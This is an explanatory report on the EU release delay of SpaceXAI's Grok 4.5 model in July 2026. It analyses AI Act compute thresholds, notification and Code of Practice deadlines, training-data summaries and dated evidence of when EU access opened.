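Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers). The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

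According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model has this status as soon as it meets the test, without any decision by the Commission. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a company that departs from them takes a risk.

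The guidelines include a formula for estimating the training compute of large language models that use all their parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) on every token. For a mixture-of-experts model such as Grok 4.5, the usual adaptation counts only the parameters active on each token:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. With 10 trillion training tokens, a model passes the threshold at about 167 billion active parameters:

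10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.67 × 10¹¹

With 20 trillion tokens, about 83 billion would be enough.

A provider also has to count the computation used for reinforcement learning and other later training. The same applies to generating synthetic data that it does not publish, including data it discards. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error.

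The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code expected the extra duties to cover only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years and urged the Commission to update it. Passing the threshold therefore doesn't show that a model is unusually dangerous by 2026 standards.

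### Did Grok 4.5 pass it?

Grok 4.5's size and training compute are still not public. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) outlines the stages of training and gives January 2026 as the cutoff for the pretraining data, but it contains neither figure. In its EU filing, xAI put the text data at more than 10 trillion tokens.

Unofficial accounts mention 1.5 trillion parameters. Machine Heart's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model* reported Musk's announcement that a model of that size, called V9-Medium, had finished training. Build Fast with AI's blog post *Grok 4.5 Review* (2026) identifies V9 as the foundation of Grok 4.5. This evidence is weak, and the figure seems to include all parameters, not just those active for each token. If it is right, training on 10 trillion tokens would have put the model over the threshold as long as at least one in nine parameters was active.

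The guidelines also allow providers to estimate compute from their hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the time in use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed actually achieved. Suppose SpaceXAI used 20,000 GB300 chips, a low reading of the "tens of thousands" that Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* quotes, and suppose each was only as fast as the older H100, for which the guidelines use a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilization, the rate the Commission assumes in its own examples, the chips would pass 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days:

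10²⁵ ÷ (20,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5) ≈ 1.01 million seconds

The GB300 is faster than the H100, and training a leading model usually takes much longer than 12 days, so Grok 4.5 very probably passed the threshold. Cursor's explanation also implies this, since the duty to notify the Commission applies only to models that meet the test in Article 51.

The Commission could provide official confirmation, since it must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. The list would not necessarily show when a company had notified the Commission.

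### When SpaceXAI had to notify the Commission

A provider has to notify the Commission "without delay" and within two weeks of the date when the model passes the threshold or when it becomes known that the model will. The European Commission's *Article 52* has the text as of 27 July 2026, after the amendments in the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the deadline is the same as in the 2025 guidelines.

Companies plan and reserve computing power before a large training run, so they usually know in advance that a model will pass the threshold. The European Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run begins and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate meets the threshold. If the estimate is lower, they have to keep monitoring their compute use in case the model passes the threshold later.

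The notification is short. It must give the model's compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and explain how the company estimated it. Providers send it through EU SEND, a secure system for submitting documents. If SpaceXAI notified the Commission because of the threshold, the Commission should have a compute figure for Grok 4.5 that the public has not seen.

Build Fast with AI says the main training run ended on 26 May. If that date is right and the model had passed the threshold by then, SpaceXAI had to notify the Commission by 9 June, a month before the launch. Under the Commission's reading, the deadline was probably much earlier, because the company would have known before the run started how much compute it would likely use. The exception would be if the model passed the threshold unexpectedly during reinforcement learning, which seems unlikely for a model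 trained on so many chips.

Article 52 doesn't stop a company from releasing a model the same day it notifies the Commission. It doesn't make notification a condition of release either, but a company that releases a model without notifying is breaking the law, and the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider.

The Commission does make a decision if a provider contests the systemic-risk label. The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Cursor employee who wrote that Grok 4.5 was being "accepted" in the EU may have meant this process, but there is no sign that SpaceXAI contested the label. Doing so would also have been hard. SpaceXAI would have had to show that Grok 4.5 fell short of the most advanced models, even though its model card advertised "frontier capabilities",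 or that the model did not present systemic risks for some other reason. The Commission does not count safeguards as a reason for an exemption.

Even a pending request would not have kept Grok 4.5 off the market. While the Commission considers the arguments, the provider must still meet its duties, and it can release the model if it does.

### Documents, a representative and safety work

Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. The provider has to prepare technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, which the AI Office can request. It has to give companies that build the model into their products enough information to understand it. It also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law and has to publish a summary of the training content. These duties concern models on the EU market, so a careful provider has the documents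 ready on the day of release, but the AI Office does not have to check them first.

Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU has to appoint a representative there before it places a model on the market. In its filing of 8 July, xAI named EDSR, at an address in Tallinn, Estonia, as its representative. It seems to have met this requirement by launch day, and the training-content summary was also ready by then, so these two requirements are unlikely to be why it waited until 14 July.

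Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their computing systems against cyberattack. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the large pretraining run, so SpaceXAI had safety and security duties, including protecting the model from theft, both while Grok 4.5 was in training and after its release.

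These are large tasks, but the Act does not set a timetable for completing them before a release. The Code of Practice sets more exact deadlines.

### What xAI promised under the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported on 31 July 2025 that xAI would sign it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists xAI as a signatory of only that chapter.

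This partial signature is easy to miss in xAI's filing for Grok 4.5. xAI answered no when asked whether it had signed the Code, including its commitments to respect rightsholders who opt out of data mining. That answer makes sense because those commitments are in the copyright chapter, which xAI did not sign. Maynard took it to mean that xAI had not signed the Code at all, but the Commission's list shows that it signed part of it.

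Because xAI did not sign the Code's transparency and copyright chapters, it has to show in another way that it complies with Article 53. The European Commission expects such companies to report their measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code. It warns that they may also receive more requests for information.

The safety chapter commits xAI to a state-of-the-art safety framework, a document describing how the company assesses risks, which levels of risk it accepts and who is responsible. xAI must confirm the framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the EU market, and no more than four weeks after notifying the Commission under Article 52. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework.

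The company also has to complete a full risk assessment before the release. It identifies how the model could cause large-scale harm, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, it has to strengthen the safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The company must also give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time of the release, which is much more detailed than a notification. The report describes the model and its safeguards, justifies the decision to release it, and gives the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen examples from each. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators, or explains why the company did not need an outside evaluator.

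In the Model Report for Grok 4.5, xAI would have to address the model's hacking abilities. In its model card, xAI reported a score of 80.4% on CyberGym, where an agent tries to reproduce crashes and build working attacks on known software vulnerabilities. xAI ran this test without its usual safeguards to measure the underlying ability. It would need to explain in the report why the risk was acceptable with the safeguards in place.

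A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, but it must provide an interim report without delay. In it, the signatory must justify the release and describe any important changes in the risks. The table applies these deadlines to SpaceXAI's worldwide launch date and its EU date, counting Monday to Friday as business days.

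| Step under the safety chapter | For an EU release on 8 July | For an EU release on 14 July |
|---|---|---|
| Last day to confirm the framework | 24 June | 30 June |
| Last day to give the AI Office the framework, if confirmed on that day | 1 July | 7 July |
| Full risk assessment complete | Before release on 8 July | Before release on 14 July |
| Model Report, or interim report | By 8 July | By 14 July |
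| Latest date for the full report, if the AI Office allows a delay | 29 July | 4 August |

After the release, signatories have to report serious incidents within fixed periods: two days if the model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. These reports could not have delayed the launch, though the company needed a process for making them.

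The Code is voluntary, so a provider that misses one of its deadlines does not automatically violate the AI Act. The provider can show by other means that it complies with Article 55. But xAI had chosen to show compliance through the Code, and breaching it would have damaged the company's position with the AI Office.

### Who was the provider?

The AI Act defines a provider as a person or organization that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. If one company trains a model for another, the provider is the company that puts its name on the model. When a group develops a model, the European Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, but depending on the case, it may treat the group itself as the provider.

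SpaceXAI is the most likely provider of Grok 4.5. The model has the company's Grok name, and the EU filing names only xAI LLC, which trades as SpaceXAI according to the model card's footnotes. The card describes the model as part of a family "from SpaceXAI and Cursor", which suggests a joint product, but the footnotes describe Cursor's contribution as supplemental training on anonymized data from its users' work.

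Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a company that modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This rule would apply to Cursor if it had independently retrained a finished Grok model. The two companies describe a joint project instead, so the rule probably doesn't apply.

Cursor still had good reason to block the model in the EU. If SpaceXAI gave Grok 4.5 to Cursor in the United States, and Cursor offered it to customers in Germany through its editor, the Commission would then consider the model to be on the EU market. SpaceXAI would be the provider unless it had clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU, in which case Cursor would become the provider and take on the duties.

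Either company would therefore have had a problem if Cursor had opened access before the work was complete. SpaceXAI's public launch note excluded the EU only for its own products and console, but its contract with Cursor may have contained a broader exclusion. Either the risk of such a problem or a broader exclusion would explain why Cursor's staff wrote that "we" had to comply.

The same reasoning applies to gateways such as OpenRouter. Making a model available through an API in the EU counts as placing it on the market, so SpaceXAI could not avoid the rules by letting EU customers use Grok 4.5 through another company.

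### When the Commission could impose fines

The Commission could not fine SpaceXAI on 8 July because its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand information, test a model, require the provider to reduce risks and order it to withdraw the model from the market.

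The Digital Omnibus did not move this date. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, confirms that the powers started on 2 August as planned. Earlier in the year, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier also gave August as the starting date while discussing access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

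The Commission had said that from 2 August it would fine providers that were not fully compliant on that date. If SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.5 in the EU on 8 July with incomplete paperwork, it would have had 25 days to finish it before fines became possible. A breach corrected by then would probably have gone unpunished.

The threat of an immediate fine therefore doesn't explain the delay. But the duties already applied, and the regulator would soon be able to impose fines. SpaceXAI's lawyers may well have preferred a six-day wait to an avoidable breach just before enforcement began.

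### Does Cursor's explanation hold up?

Cursor's staff cited "notification requirements" in *Grok 4.5 Not showing in Models on 3.10.20*. If they meant the notification under Article 52, it explains little of the delay. SpaceXAI probably had to send it by early June and did not have to wait for a response. Even if the company had forgotten, it could have met the requirement late by sending the compute estimate on launch day, 8 July.

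The explanation makes more sense if Cursor's staff meant the Code of Practice. The Code uses the headings "Framework notifications" and "Model Report notifications" for the duties to give those documents to the AI Office. Companies use the Code to comply with the Act, so staff answering questions on a forum could easily have described these duties as requirements of the Act. They had also told a customer that the requirements applied before a new model was made available, which fits the Code better than Article 52.

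The dates also fit. xAI (2026) published a version of its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* with 30 June 2026 in the file name, two weeks before Grok 4.5 entered the EU market on 14 July. If the company confirmed this framework on 30 June and treated the two-week rule as applying to it, it could not release the model in the EU until 14 July, and a launch there on 8 July would have been too early.

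This is the best available evidence that a specific deadline caused the delay, but it is circumstantial. The date in the file name may not be the day the company formally confirmed the document. xAI (2025) is an earlier framework, last updated on 30 December, in which the company said it complied with California's law on frontier AI. If that framework already satisfied the EU Code, the June version may have been only an update. The Code requires companies to send updates to the AI Office within five business days but doesn't clearly require them to wait two weeks before a release. The match with 14 July could then be a coincidence, or the result of a cautious reading by the company's lawyers.

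The Model Report may also have been unfinished. Forkast's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5* criticized the company for launching without a model card, the public document in which developers usually describe a model's abilities and safety tests. The card that SpaceXAI later published is dated 14 July, the day of the EU release. A model card is much shorter than a Model Report, but both draw on the same tests, so the company may have been completing the two together. Even an unfinished Model Report would not necessarily have ruled out an EU launch on 8 July, since SpaceXAI could have sent an interim version and asked for up to 15 business days to finish it.

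There is also a good case that the delay came from SpaceXAI's own timetable. SpaceXAI controlled every step that might have held up the EU release. It could have notified the European Commission before training began and confirmed its framework by 24 June. The Commission encourages providers to contact the AI Office during training so that they can release their models on time. SpaceXAI also appears to have chosen the EU date in advance, because its filing of 8 July already gave 14 July, and a company waiting for a regulator's decision could not have been so sure of the day.

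These explanations are compatible. SpaceXAI may have had real duties to complete before the EU release and still have caused the delay by launching elsewhere before completing them. Cursor's staff would then have been right about what the companies were waiting for.

Three dates would largely settle the question: when SpaceXAI notified the Commission under Article 52, when it confirmed the framework, and when it sent the AI Office a Model Report or interim report. If it had done all of this by 8 July and the framework had been in place for two weeks, neither the Act nor the Code would explain the wait. If it confirmed a new framework on 30 June or finished the risk assessment after 8 July, Cursor's account would be much stronger. The Commission keeps such submissions confidential where they contain trade secrets, so an answer is most likely to come from the companies.

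### The investigation of Grok on X

The Commission was already investigating Grok under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. On 26 January 2026 it opened a case against X, Musk's social network. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the case concerns the way X added Grok's features to the platform. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed the risks beforehand, including the spread of manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material. It also extended an older investigation into how X recommends posts.

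No available source links this case to the Grok 4.5 delay. It began more than five months before the launch and concerns the use of Grok on X, where SpaceXAI was not yet offering the new model. The Digital Services Act also refers to "systemic risks", but it applies the term to platforms and has its own rules for assessing those risks. The investigation may have made SpaceXAI more careful in its dealings with the Commission, though nobody at the company has said so.

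The case could matter more when SpaceXAI brings Grok 4.5 to X, which it plans to do, according to the model card. One question in the investigation is whether X should have sent the Commission a risk assessment before adding Grok features that significantly changed the platform's risks. Adding Grok 4.5 to X could raise that question again, but using it in Cursor or a terminal would not.

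## When did EU access open, and what did SpaceXAI file first?

In the training-content summary it prepared under the AI Act, dated 8 July 2026, xAI wrote that Grok 4.5 would enter the EU market on 14 July, six days after its release elsewhere. Neither SpaceXAI nor Cursor seems to have confirmed afterwards that access opened that day. The first dated announcement of EU access is an entry for 17 July in SpaceXAI's *Release Notes*, and it covers only the API console. Cursor had opened the model to EU customers by 26 July. Neither company seems to have published an EU date for Grok Build.

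On launch day, SpaceXAI had an exact date in its EU paperwork but told customers only "mid-July". Its guide for developers said it expected console access "later this month". The company may have avoided promising a particular day in case the work ran late. It is unclear when xAI put the summary online, so on 8 July EU customers may not have been able to look up the date, though Maynard had found the document by 23 July.

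The filing and the release notes may both be right. The market date refers to the first channel to open, so the two dates are consistent if Cursor or Grok Build opened on 14 July and the console followed three days later. Otherwise, 14 July was a target that SpaceXAI missed by a few days and never corrected.

### The evidence by date

Two change logs from Tech Dev Notes provide a check on SpaceXAI's own dates. *xAI Docs* tracks changes to the developer documentation, and *xAI Website* (2026) tracks changes to the main site. The table also includes the consumer apps, which SpaceXAI left out of the July launch and added two weeks later, as it announced in *Bringing Grok 4.5 to iOS, Android, Web, and X* (2026).

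| Date in 2026 | Event or document | What it shows about EU access |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Training-content summary from xAI | Planned EU market date of 14 July |
| 8 July | Launch post from SpaceXAI | Closed in all SpaceXAI products and the console; expected in mid-July |
| After 12 July | Cursor staff reply in *Grok 4.5 not showing in agents dropdown or model settings* | Block in Cursor possibly still in force |
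| 15 July, 02:07 UTC | Grok 4.5 added to the list of model cards, per Tech Dev Notes | No direct evidence |
| 16 July | Launch post re-dated to 16 July, per Tech Dev Notes | No reason recorded |
| 17 July | Release notes from SpaceXAI | Console open to EU users |
| 21 July, 22:17 UTC | "Not available yet" note removed from the model's overview page, per Tech Dev Notes | Documentation now consistent with an open console |
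| 22 July | Grok 4.5 added to grok.com, X and the phone apps by SpaceXAI | EU not mentioned |
| By 26 July | Launch post edited by Cursor | "Now available everywhere" |
| By 13 August | Help page from Cursor | EU access confirmed by name |

### The API console

SpaceXAI's release notes for 17 July list Grok 4.5 as "now available in the API console for EU users". The company does edit old entries, and by November it had changed its own name and the names of several voice models in notes from earlier in the year. But the EU entry has the same date and wording in a copy of the page last updated on 17 July and in SpaceXAI's *Release Notes* (2026), so the company did not rewrite it later.

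It is unclear when customers could first read the entry, because Tech Dev Notes did not record until 21 July that the documentation described the model as available to EU users. Its short entries for 17 and 18 July do not mention the EU. SpaceXAI may have written the note on 17 July and published it four days later, or Tech Dev Notes may have missed it at first. In either case, the model's overview page was out of date. A developer in Paris who checked that page on 20 July would have read that the console was still closed to EU users, perhaps days after it had opened.

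On the narrowest estimate, the console therefore opened in the EU between 14 and 17 July, so API customers there waited six to nine days. The 14 July date is based on the filing, since SpaceXAI had little reason to open the console before the market date it had declared. If the change log is more reliable than the date in the release notes, the latest opening date is 21 July, a wait of 13 days.

SpaceXAI also changed the date of its launch post on 16 July, across the homepage and news pages. That date falls between the filing's and the console's, so the change could have marked the EU opening, but it could just as easily have been meant to move the post up the news page. A copy of the post dated 16 July is not evidence of a second launch.

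### Cursor

The date when EU access opened is less certain for Cursor. The Mac user who found no Grok models was running a version built at 21:39 UTC on 12 July, so the staff reply in *Grok 4.5 not showing in agents dropdown or model settings* came after that. The staff member wrote that, in the EU, a refresh would not make the model appear "until it's enabled", which suggests that the block was still in place.

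In the same reply, the staff member wrote that Grok 4.5 "wasn't available in the EU at first". This wording doesn't establish that the block had ended, because Cursor had used a similar past-tense phrase in *Grok 4.5 Not showing in Models on 3.10.20*, in a reply that also told customers the model was not available in the EU yet. Cursor staff probably reused the phrase. The staff member also may not have known whether the block was still in place, since they directed the user to another thread for updates.

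Cursor had added the line "now available everywhere" to its launch post by 26 July. "Everywhere" could be loose wording, but Cursor later confirmed on its help page that the model was available in every country where it normally offers models, "including the EU". That page dates from 13 August at the latest, so it supports reading "everywhere" as including the EU but doesn't narrow down when access opened there.

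EU access in Cursor therefore opened between 14 and 26 July, if the filing is right about the earliest date. A date near the start of that period is more likely, because Cursor had launched the model on the same day as SpaceXAI and both companies were waiting for the same legal work. Even a two-day delay would have made EU subscribers miss the end of the discounted first week.

### Grok Build, the Office add-ins and the consumer apps

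SpaceXAI's launch note applied to all its products, so Grok Build could have opened in the EU on 14 July, with the console, or on some other day. Developers who signed in to Grok Build with an API key could probably use the new model there by 17 July, because the tool sends their requests through the same API. For people using it through a SuperGrok or X subscription, the earliest possible date is 14 July, and there is no firm latest date. The same is true of the add-ins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

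The consumer apps probably never had a separate EU delay. When SpaceXAI added Grok 4.5 to grok.com, X and the phone apps on 22 July, it wrote that the model "now powers Grok wherever you use it". This announcement did not include an EU exclusion, although the earlier launch post had. According to the release notes, the console had by then been open to EU users for several days.

This also brought the model to X, where the European Commission was already investigating earlier Grok features. SpaceXAI did not mention a risk assessment in its announcement.

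### What the first summary disclosed

The five-page summary follows a template from the AI Office, which consists mostly of tick boxes and short text fields.

After naming itself and its Estonian representative, xAI ticked the largest size band for all four types of data:

- Text: more than 10 trillion tokens
- Images: more than 1 billion
- Audio: more than 1 million hours
- Video: more than 1 million hours

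A million hours is about 114 years of continuous playback. Grok 4.5 accepts only text and images and replies only in text, so customers would not have guessed from using it that its training included so much sound and video. xAI gives clips and social media videos as examples of both.

The company collected the data up to June 2026, a month before the release. The model card gives an earlier cutoff of January for pretraining data, and Tech Dev Notes found a knowledge cutoff of 1 February in the developer documentation. The dates probably differ because the summary covers every stage of training. The later stages used newer material, but most of the model's knowledge of the world comes from pretraining. xAI says it continues to refine the model on new data.

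xAI answered yes to every question about types of sources. It used public datasets, commercially licensed text and images, private data from other third parties, pages collected by its own web crawler, data from users, and synthetic data (material generated by AI models). The crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages automatically, collected data from January 2024 to June 2026. The user data came from people's conversations with Grok, subject to their privacy settings, and from the company's other services, which xAI did not name.

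The descriptions of these sources are too vague to identify almost any of them. In the template's field for large public datasets, xAI wrote only that the data came from "publicly available sources from the Internet". It left the field for other public datasets blank. In the field for the most relevant domain names that the crawler visited, xAI listed kinds of site, such as patent databases, document-sharing platforms and "region-specific portals", but named no domains. A newspaper or photographer could not tell from this whether xAI had used their work.

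The most surprising omission from the summary is the trillions of tokens of training data from Cursor. Cursor was still a separate company, so the data may belong under private datasets from third parties, where the template has a line for naming any that are publicly known. xAI wrote "Not applicable" there. It may have meant its general references to third parties and users to cover the Cursor data, but a reader of the summary would not learn about one of the model's main ingredients.

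In the copyright section, xAI answered no about the Code of Practice; it had signed only the code's safety chapter. In many cases, EU law lets rightsholders opt their works out of text and data mining (automated copying and analysis), and the template has a field for the opt-out methods a provider respects. xAI wrote that it "respects opt-out signals". Its one example was that it does not train on X data from users who have opted out. It did not explain how website owners could opt out.

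To keep out illegal material, xAI reported using filters, keyword rules and AI classifiers. It gave no figures for how much they removed.

### What changed in version 2

xAI updated the summary on 12 August to cover Grok 4.6, which it had developed from Grok 4.5 through further training. By then its legal name was SpacexAI LLC. The document is still titled as a summary for Grok 4.5, but its market date is now 12 August, the date for Grok 4.6, and 14 July no longer appears. Someone who opened only this version could easily conclude that Grok 4.5 had reached the EU a month later than planned.

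| Subject | Version 1, 8 July | Version 2, 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6, fine-tuned from Grok 4.5 |
| EU market date | 14 July | 12 August |
| Cursor data | Not mentioned | Anonymized workflow data, used for Grok 4.6 |
| Source of social media posts | Not named | X |
| Other public datasets | Blank | Public repositories, online platforms and specialized websites |
| Private third-party data | Many "domains and contexts" | Also licensed visual content, creators' content and custom datasets |
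| Models that generated synthetic data | The company's own, "including Grok" | The company's own, including Grok 4.3 |
| Websites linked to piracy | Not mentioned | A US government list helps decide which sites to exclude |
| Opt-outs | Example of X users | Also instructions from websites not to train on their content |

Cursor now appears, but only in the description of the extra training for Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI still did not list Cursor data among the sources for Grok 4.5, although both partners had publicly said the model used it.

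The additions on copyright are more useful. The company wrote that it uses the US Trade Representative's list of "notorious markets" for counterfeiting and piracy as a signal when deciding which websites to exclude, but it did not promise to exclude every site on the list. It also wrote that it respects instructions not to train its generative models on crawled content. It did not specify what form these instructions must take, so website owners still could not be sure that the crawler would recognize theirs.

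X is the only website the company named as a source of crawled content. Some descriptions became less specific. The company removed patent databases from the kinds of site it listed as crawled, and photographs from its examples of images. The data for Grok 4.5 had presumably not changed, so these edits probably reflect a change in wording or in what the company wanted to emphasize.

According to version 2, the company used synthetic data where specialized material was scarce, for example in certain languages or kinds of task, and to produce examples for coding, reasoning and safety training. Employees and "tutors", people who create training material for the company, wrote other data themselves and used the company's models to generate text and audio conversations.

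The Commission's power to fine providers took effect ten days before this update. That may have encouraged the company to add detail, but the company needed to file a new version for Grok 4.6 anyway. All the added detail is in the text fields. The tick-box answers about data sizes and sources are all the same as in July, and so is the "No" about the Code.

### How the summary compares with those of other companies

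Maynard compared the first version of xAI's summary with others in a dataset of 11 models from nine providers. Six of them, including Grok 4.5, were in the largest band for text, and the other five were in the middle band, between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens.

The bands are too wide to rank the leading models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark are in the same bands as Grok 4.5 for text, images, audio and video. The top text band would include both a model trained on 11 trillion tokens and one trained on 100 trillion. It also includes SmolLM3-3B, an open Hugging Face model with only three billion parameters.

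The middle band covers a 10,000-fold range. Bria, which makes image generators, was the only provider in the dataset to add a precise figure. It reported up to 19.2 billion tokens of text, and a model near the top of the same band could have used about 500 times as much. xAI could also have given a figure, but the template did not require it.

Maynard found larger differences in the sources. Meta, OpenAI and xAI each reported using all six main types: public, licensed, private third-party, crawled, user and synthetic data. Swiss AI reported only public datasets for its open model Apertus-70B, and Bria reported only commercially licensed data. SpeakLeash, which develops the Polish model Bielik, reported neither private third-party data nor user data. xAI's range of sources was therefore typical of the large commercial developers in the comparison.

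These answers show which kinds of data a provider used, but not how much of each. A company that used a little licensed text and one that used a lot would both answer yes. Some providers also skipped questions. Google answered only three of the six source questions, and Maynard treats the blanks as unknown rather than as no. Microsoft sometimes wrote a description where the template asked for yes or no.

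The companies supplied all the information, and Maynard notes that nobody has audited it. Three of the 11 entries are versions of Microsoft's Phi model, so the dataset is not a balanced sample of the market. A search on 23 July found six more summaries, including ones for Adobe and Meta image models. Maynard had not yet checked these six and left them out of the comparison.

Some of the shortcomings of xAI's summary come from the template. The European Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline" that should improve transparency while protecting trade secrets. A coalition of 38 organizations representing creators and rightsholders objected that the Commission's rules do not give them enough information to exercise their rights, though this criticism was not about Grok 4.5. But the template did have fields for datasets and domain names, and xAI chose to fill them with broad categories.

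## Were later Grok models and rival models also held back in the EU?

SpaceXAI did not repeat the delay with its next models. Grok 4.6 launched in the EU on 12 August 2026, the same day as elsewhere, and the companies announced no EU exception for Grok 4.7 in September. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not seem to have held back comparable models because of the AI Act either. But OpenAI and Google both released models before publishing the training-content summary that the Act requires, so launching on time doesn't prove that a company had finished the paperwork.

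In July, an EU customer asked in Cursor's feedback thread how other labs avoided such delays, and whether every new Grok would reach Europe one minor version late. SpaceXAI followed Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.6 after 35 days. If EU access to Grok 4.5 opened on 14 July, customers there lacked the newest model for six of those 35 days.

### Grok 4.6

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) announced the model's release in Cursor, Grok Build and the API on 12 August. Unlike the Grok 4.5 post, it has no note about the EU. xAI's updated training-content summary gives the same day as the EU market date. This time, EU subscribers could also use the full launch promotion, a week of double usage in Grok Build and Cursor.

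Amazon added Grok 4.6 to Bedrock, its cloud service for running models from many developers, a week later. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) says customers could use it from every AWS region with Bedrock, several of which are in the EU. AWS offered one routing option that kept requests within the United States and another that could send them to data centres worldwide. It did not announce one that kept requests within the EU, so a European company with strict rules on where its data went may still have been unable to use the model.

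The EU launch of Grok 4.6 was probably easier because SpaceXAI fine-tuned Grok 4.5 instead of training a new model from scratch. The company gave Grok 4.6 a longer supplemental training run than Grok 4.5 had received, with more model-generated and engineering data. It then used Grok 4.5 to produce new worked examples for Grok 4.6 to imitate, and finished with reinforcement learning on agentic tasks.

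A provider that trains a model further can update its existing training-content summary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* asks for an update every six months, or sooner if the new data changes the content significantly, and says the new version should be published alongside the modified model. xAI's second version, dated 12 August, follows this guidance.

SpaceXAI may also not have needed to notify the Commission about Grok 4.6, because the model was fine-tuned from the same large pretraining run as Grok 4.5. The Commission counts a model's life from that run, so on this reading SpaceXAI had already notified it of the underlying model. The company also had its Estonian representative in place from July.

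The safety work was harder to reuse. Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, and Grok 4.5 scored 56. A risk assessment of the weaker model would not have been enough for the stronger one. SpaceXAI described its pre-release testing of Grok 4.6 as its widest ever, so the company seems to have done substantial new work and still released the model everywhere on the same day.

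SpaceXAI also prepared an EU release for another new model in the meantime. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026) covers Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 and gives 29 July as both its own date and the model's EU market date. For Grok 4.5, those two dates were six days apart. The voice model was trained on less text, between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens, and may not have passed the threshold for systemic risk, in which case the company had much less to prepare.

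### Grok 4.7 and Grok 4.8

Grok 4.7 is a better test of whether the July delay was likely to recur, because it has a new base model, which Cursor describes as larger than Grok 4.6's. A base model is the version produced by the first phase of training, and developers often reuse one across several releases (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). SpaceXAI could not cover the new base model with a small change to existing documents, so Grok 4.7 would probably have needed its own notification and training-content summary.

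SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September, seven weeks after the Commission gained the power to impose fines. If the company had been behind with its EU work, it would have had more reason to wait then than in July. But Cursor announced the model as "available today" in its desktop, web and iOS versions, command-line tool and SDK, with no exception for the EU. Deutscher doesn't mention an exception either.

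This is weaker evidence than a dated filing. Cursor's German launch page for Grok 4.5 also advertised the model without mentioning that German customers could not use it. However, SpaceXAI and Cursor both disclosed the July restriction in their main English announcements, and EU customers noticed the missing model within hours. No similar complaints about Grok 4.7 seem to have appeared, so it was probably available in the EU from launch day.

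There is no known training-content summary for Grok 4.7, but one may exist, since researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) found that these documents are often hard to locate. A summary would establish the model's EU release date, as the earlier ones did for Grok 4.5 and 4.6.

SpaceXAI's next model, Grok 4.8, was still unreleased in late November. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported that Musk blamed its longer development partly on a rewrite of the company's training software. On 29 November, Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) described the model as in beta testing, with no public price or release date. By then, customers everywhere had waited 69 days since Grok 4.7 for a new model, much longer than EU customers had waited for Grok 4.5.

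The planned limited rollout could also make an EU delay harder to recognize. If SpaceXAI first gives Grok 4.8 to a small group, most customers outside the EU will have to wait too, so the fair comparison would be between the dates of general access in the EU and elsewhere.

### Grok's earlier delays in Europe

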